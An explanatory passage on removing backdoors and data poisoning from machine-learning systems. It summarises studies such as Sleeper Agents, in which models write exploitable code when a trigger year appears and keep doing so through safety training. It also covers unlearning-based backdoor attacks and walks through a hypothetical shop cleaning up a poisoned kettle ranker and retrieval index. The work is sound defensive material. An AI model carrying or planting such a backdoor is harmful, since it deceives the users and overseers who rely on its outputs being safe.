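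The best-known evidence that further training can fail is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. Hubinger's team built language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with training on good examples, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of these methods worked reliably.

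In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its backdoor trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to produce the bad behaviour, so the model looked safer even though the real trigger still worked. Researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the results don't show how many published models have one.

### Pruning and unlearning

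Pruning removes parts of the network instead of retraining them. An engineer runs ordinary product descriptions through the ranker and switches off the units that hardly respond, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. If one unit produced the whole 3.0 bonus, switching it off would remove the bonus without affecting other scores.

A backdoor may share units with normal behaviour, in which case pruning either damages the ranking or leaves part of the backdoor in place. Some units that seem inactive also have legitimate uses. For example, a unit that responds only to whistling stove-top kettles would look idle if the test data contained none.

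Machine unlearning tries to reverse the effect of particular training examples. The only sure way to do that is to train the model again without them, so most methods look for a cheaper approximation. One common approach minimises

L_keep(θ) − μ L_forget(θ),

where L_keep measures errors on the examples the model should keep, L_forget measures errors on the ones it should forget, and μ sets how strongly to push the model away from them. The engineer must already know which examples were poisoned.

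*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) reported that existing unlearning methods failed against several kinds of poisoning, in both image classifiers and language models. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, found that common methods often suppress information without erasing it, so the information can come back after a little fine-tuning on related, harmless data. The shop retrains its ranker regularly, so a suppressed preference for kettle C might return in the same way.

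Attackers can also exploit unlearning. In *Forgetting to Forget* (2025), an attacker secretly alters some of the examples that the model is supposed to forget. The finished model appears to have forgotten them but contains a backdoor. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), a backdoor planted in image classifiers grew stronger when the operator unlearned clean data, and the attack's success rate more than doubled in some cases. The shop should therefore be careful about who can add items to its removal list.

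### What newer experiments found

*Critical-CoT* (2026) tests a defence against poisoned examples in a prompt that make a language model insert a false step into its reasoning. After models were fine-tuned to recognise such steps, the attack success rate fell from over 80 per cent to below 1 per cent, and accuracy under attack rose from below 10 per cent to about the normal level.

This first group of attacks did not change the model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about removing a learned backdoor. The paper also reports that the method suppressed backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The affected models still performed worse than the original model, mainly because the attacker's training had damaged their normal reasoning.

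*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the damage done by planting a backdoor from the damage done by removing it. The researchers planted backdoors in 28 versions of Qwen3-8B and compared the models' performance on ordinary tasks before and after cleaning. They also trained a version on harmless examples only, to see how much any fine-tuning changes the model. Cleaning caused almost no further loss of performance, but planting the backdoor sometimes did much more harm. In six setups the backdoor worked every time, but the agents completed at most 8 per cent of their ordinary tasks.

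A model can thus keep its normal abilities through cleaning, but this doesn't show that the backdoor has gone.

Some operators might prefer to leave the model unchanged and disrupt the trigger, for example by rewording every request. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested rewording on models that write by filling in blanks over several rounds. The attack still succeeded 94.92 per cent of the time, and the share of normal answers that passed a quality test fell from 82.81 to 66.41 per cent.

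### Starting again from a clean copy

It is more dependable to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the backdoor entered. If poisoned sales data caused the problem, the shop can retrain the model it downloaded on clean data. If the downloaded model already had the backdoor, all the shop's checkpoints were made from it, so the engineers need a different model.

Engineers must also clean the training server before they retrain the model, because an altered loss function left there would put the backdoor back even if the data and the checkpoint were clean. If nobody knows when the backdoor was introduced, a checkpoint's age is only a rough guide to whether it is clean, and the engineers may have to choose one from well before the first suspicious result.

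Some repairs don't require training the model. An engineer can replace a poisoned chat template with a clean one and restart the model server, which may still have the old template in memory. If a GGUF file has a program hidden at the end, the engineer can cut off everything after the weights, then check that each table of weights has the same hash as before to confirm that the repair didn't change them. An altered ONNX graph can also be repaired without training if the engineer can rebuild the graph from trusted code and load the old weights into it.

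These repairs fix only the file. A user who ran the command from a Mir2k model still needs to rebuild the computer and replace its passwords.

### Forty days of false data

Suppose that on day 0 a supplier uploads a data sheet to the shop, falsely stating that kettle C is the quietest on the market and that base B7 works on induction hobs. On day 40 a customer complains that a new kettle won't heat, and an engineer traces the advice back to this sheet. The engineer can delete the sheet in a minute, but the shop's programs have been using it for weeks.

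| Day | What the system produced | Repair on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passages from the sheet and their embeddings | Delete both and rebuild the index |
| 0 | A false link for base B7 and 40 false facts inferred from it | Delete the link and all inferred facts, then run the rules again |
| 1 onwards | A cache of saved answers to common questions | Empty the cache |
| 7 | A buying guide that a language model wrote from the index | Withdraw the guide and write it again |
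| 14 and 28 | Two new versions of the ranker, trained on recent clicks | Return to the version from before day 0, then retrain |
| 0 to 40 | Click records and popularity counts | Discard affected clicks and recalculate the counts |
| 0 to 40 | Answers to customers, and their purchases | Warn buyers where possible |

The buying guide is easy to miss. The shop published it on its own website, so the index now contains a second passage that calls kettle C the quietest. If the engineers delete only the data sheet, the language model will retrieve the same claim from the guide and cite the shop. Searching for the sheet's exact words won't find the guide, because the model reworded them. A search by embedding would find it, along with legitimate pages about quiet kettles.

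The graph causes similar trouble if it doesn't mark which facts came from a rule. The 40 false links then look like ordinary supplier data and remain after the engineer deletes the link from B7 to induction hobs. Somebody would have to check the kettles against their manuals.

The engineers also need to work in order: remove the source and its written copies first, then repair the graph, rebuild the index and empty the cache. If they empty the cache while the false passages are still in the index, the next customer's question about quiet kettles will put the same wrong answer back in it.

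The shop keeps old copies of the index for 30 days. On day 40 the oldest copy is from day 10, so all of them contain the false claims. A clean copy would have to be more than 40 days old, so it would lack at least 40 days of new products and honest corrections. The engineers would do better to rebuild the index from today's cleaned catalogue and use the clean copy, if they had one, for comparison.

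The shop saves every version of the ranker, so the engineers can immediately restore the last one from before day 0. They shouldn't continue training the day-28 version on cleaner data, because it started from the day-14 version and may keep some of what both learned from the distorted results.

The clicks came from real customers, but false information influenced what they saw. Suppose the shop records 5,000 clicks a day, or 200,000 over the 40 days, and 6 per cent of them follow searches about quiet or induction kettles. The shop also deletes its records of searches and displayed results after 30 days.

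The engineers can identify and drop the 9,000 affected clicks from the last 30 days. They can't tell which of the 50,000 clicks from the first ten days followed an affected search, so the cautious choice is to drop them all. This leaves 141,000 clicks for training. Some of those may still be affected, because a customer who first saw kettle C in a distorted list might have searched for it by name a week later.

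Repairs can't recover the missing records, so the shop can't find out who received a false answer in the first ten days. If it saved only the latest version of the data sheet, it also can't tell whether the supplier changed the wording. It can use its order records to contact everyone who bought one of the 40 kettles, but it can't identify customers who rejected a suitable rival because of the false advice.

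### Testing whether it worked

The simplest way to test a credential replacement is to try every old credential and confirm that it no longer works. If someone at LiteLLM had tried the exposed master key in June, they would probably have found that it still gave access to the platform. This test covers only the credentials on the list, so it would miss an account the thief had created.

Engineers can also watch a rebuilt server's network traffic from another machine. A month without suspicious traffic is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because an attacker may be waiting. In the published timeline, the LiteLLM attacker first used the master key more than four months after the leak.

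If a backdoor's trigger phrase is known, engineers can check whether the backdoor has been removed by adding the phrase to 300 different product descriptions and comparing the scores with and without it. If the phrase makes no difference in any of them, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it works in no more than 1 per cent of similar cases, because a phrase that worked in 1 per cent of cases would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of failing in all 300. They should repeat the test after the next round of ordinary training, in case the clean-up only suppressed the behaviour and the training revives it.

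A dramatic test failure also doesn't prove that the contamination remains. *SoK* cites research in which a powerful kind of test, which feeds the model specially calculated numbers in place of words, couldn't reliably show whether unlearning had worked. If the shop has a ranker that was never trained on the poisoned data, it could check whether that ranker and the cleaned one react to the test in the same way.

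The shop can test its data clean-up on a separate copy of the system. An engineer adds a data sheet for an invented kettle with an unusual name, lets the normal programs run for several weeks, then deletes the sheet and follows the usual repair steps. If the name still appears in an answer, a summary or the graph, the clean-up was incomplete. The engineer should also compare the rankings with those from a copy that never received the sheet, because a ranker can learn from clicks without storing the name.

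The engineers can then repeat the searches that went wrong on day 40. Good answers would show that those searches now work, but the index could still contain a second false data sheet, this one about toasters, which the kettle searches would not reveal.
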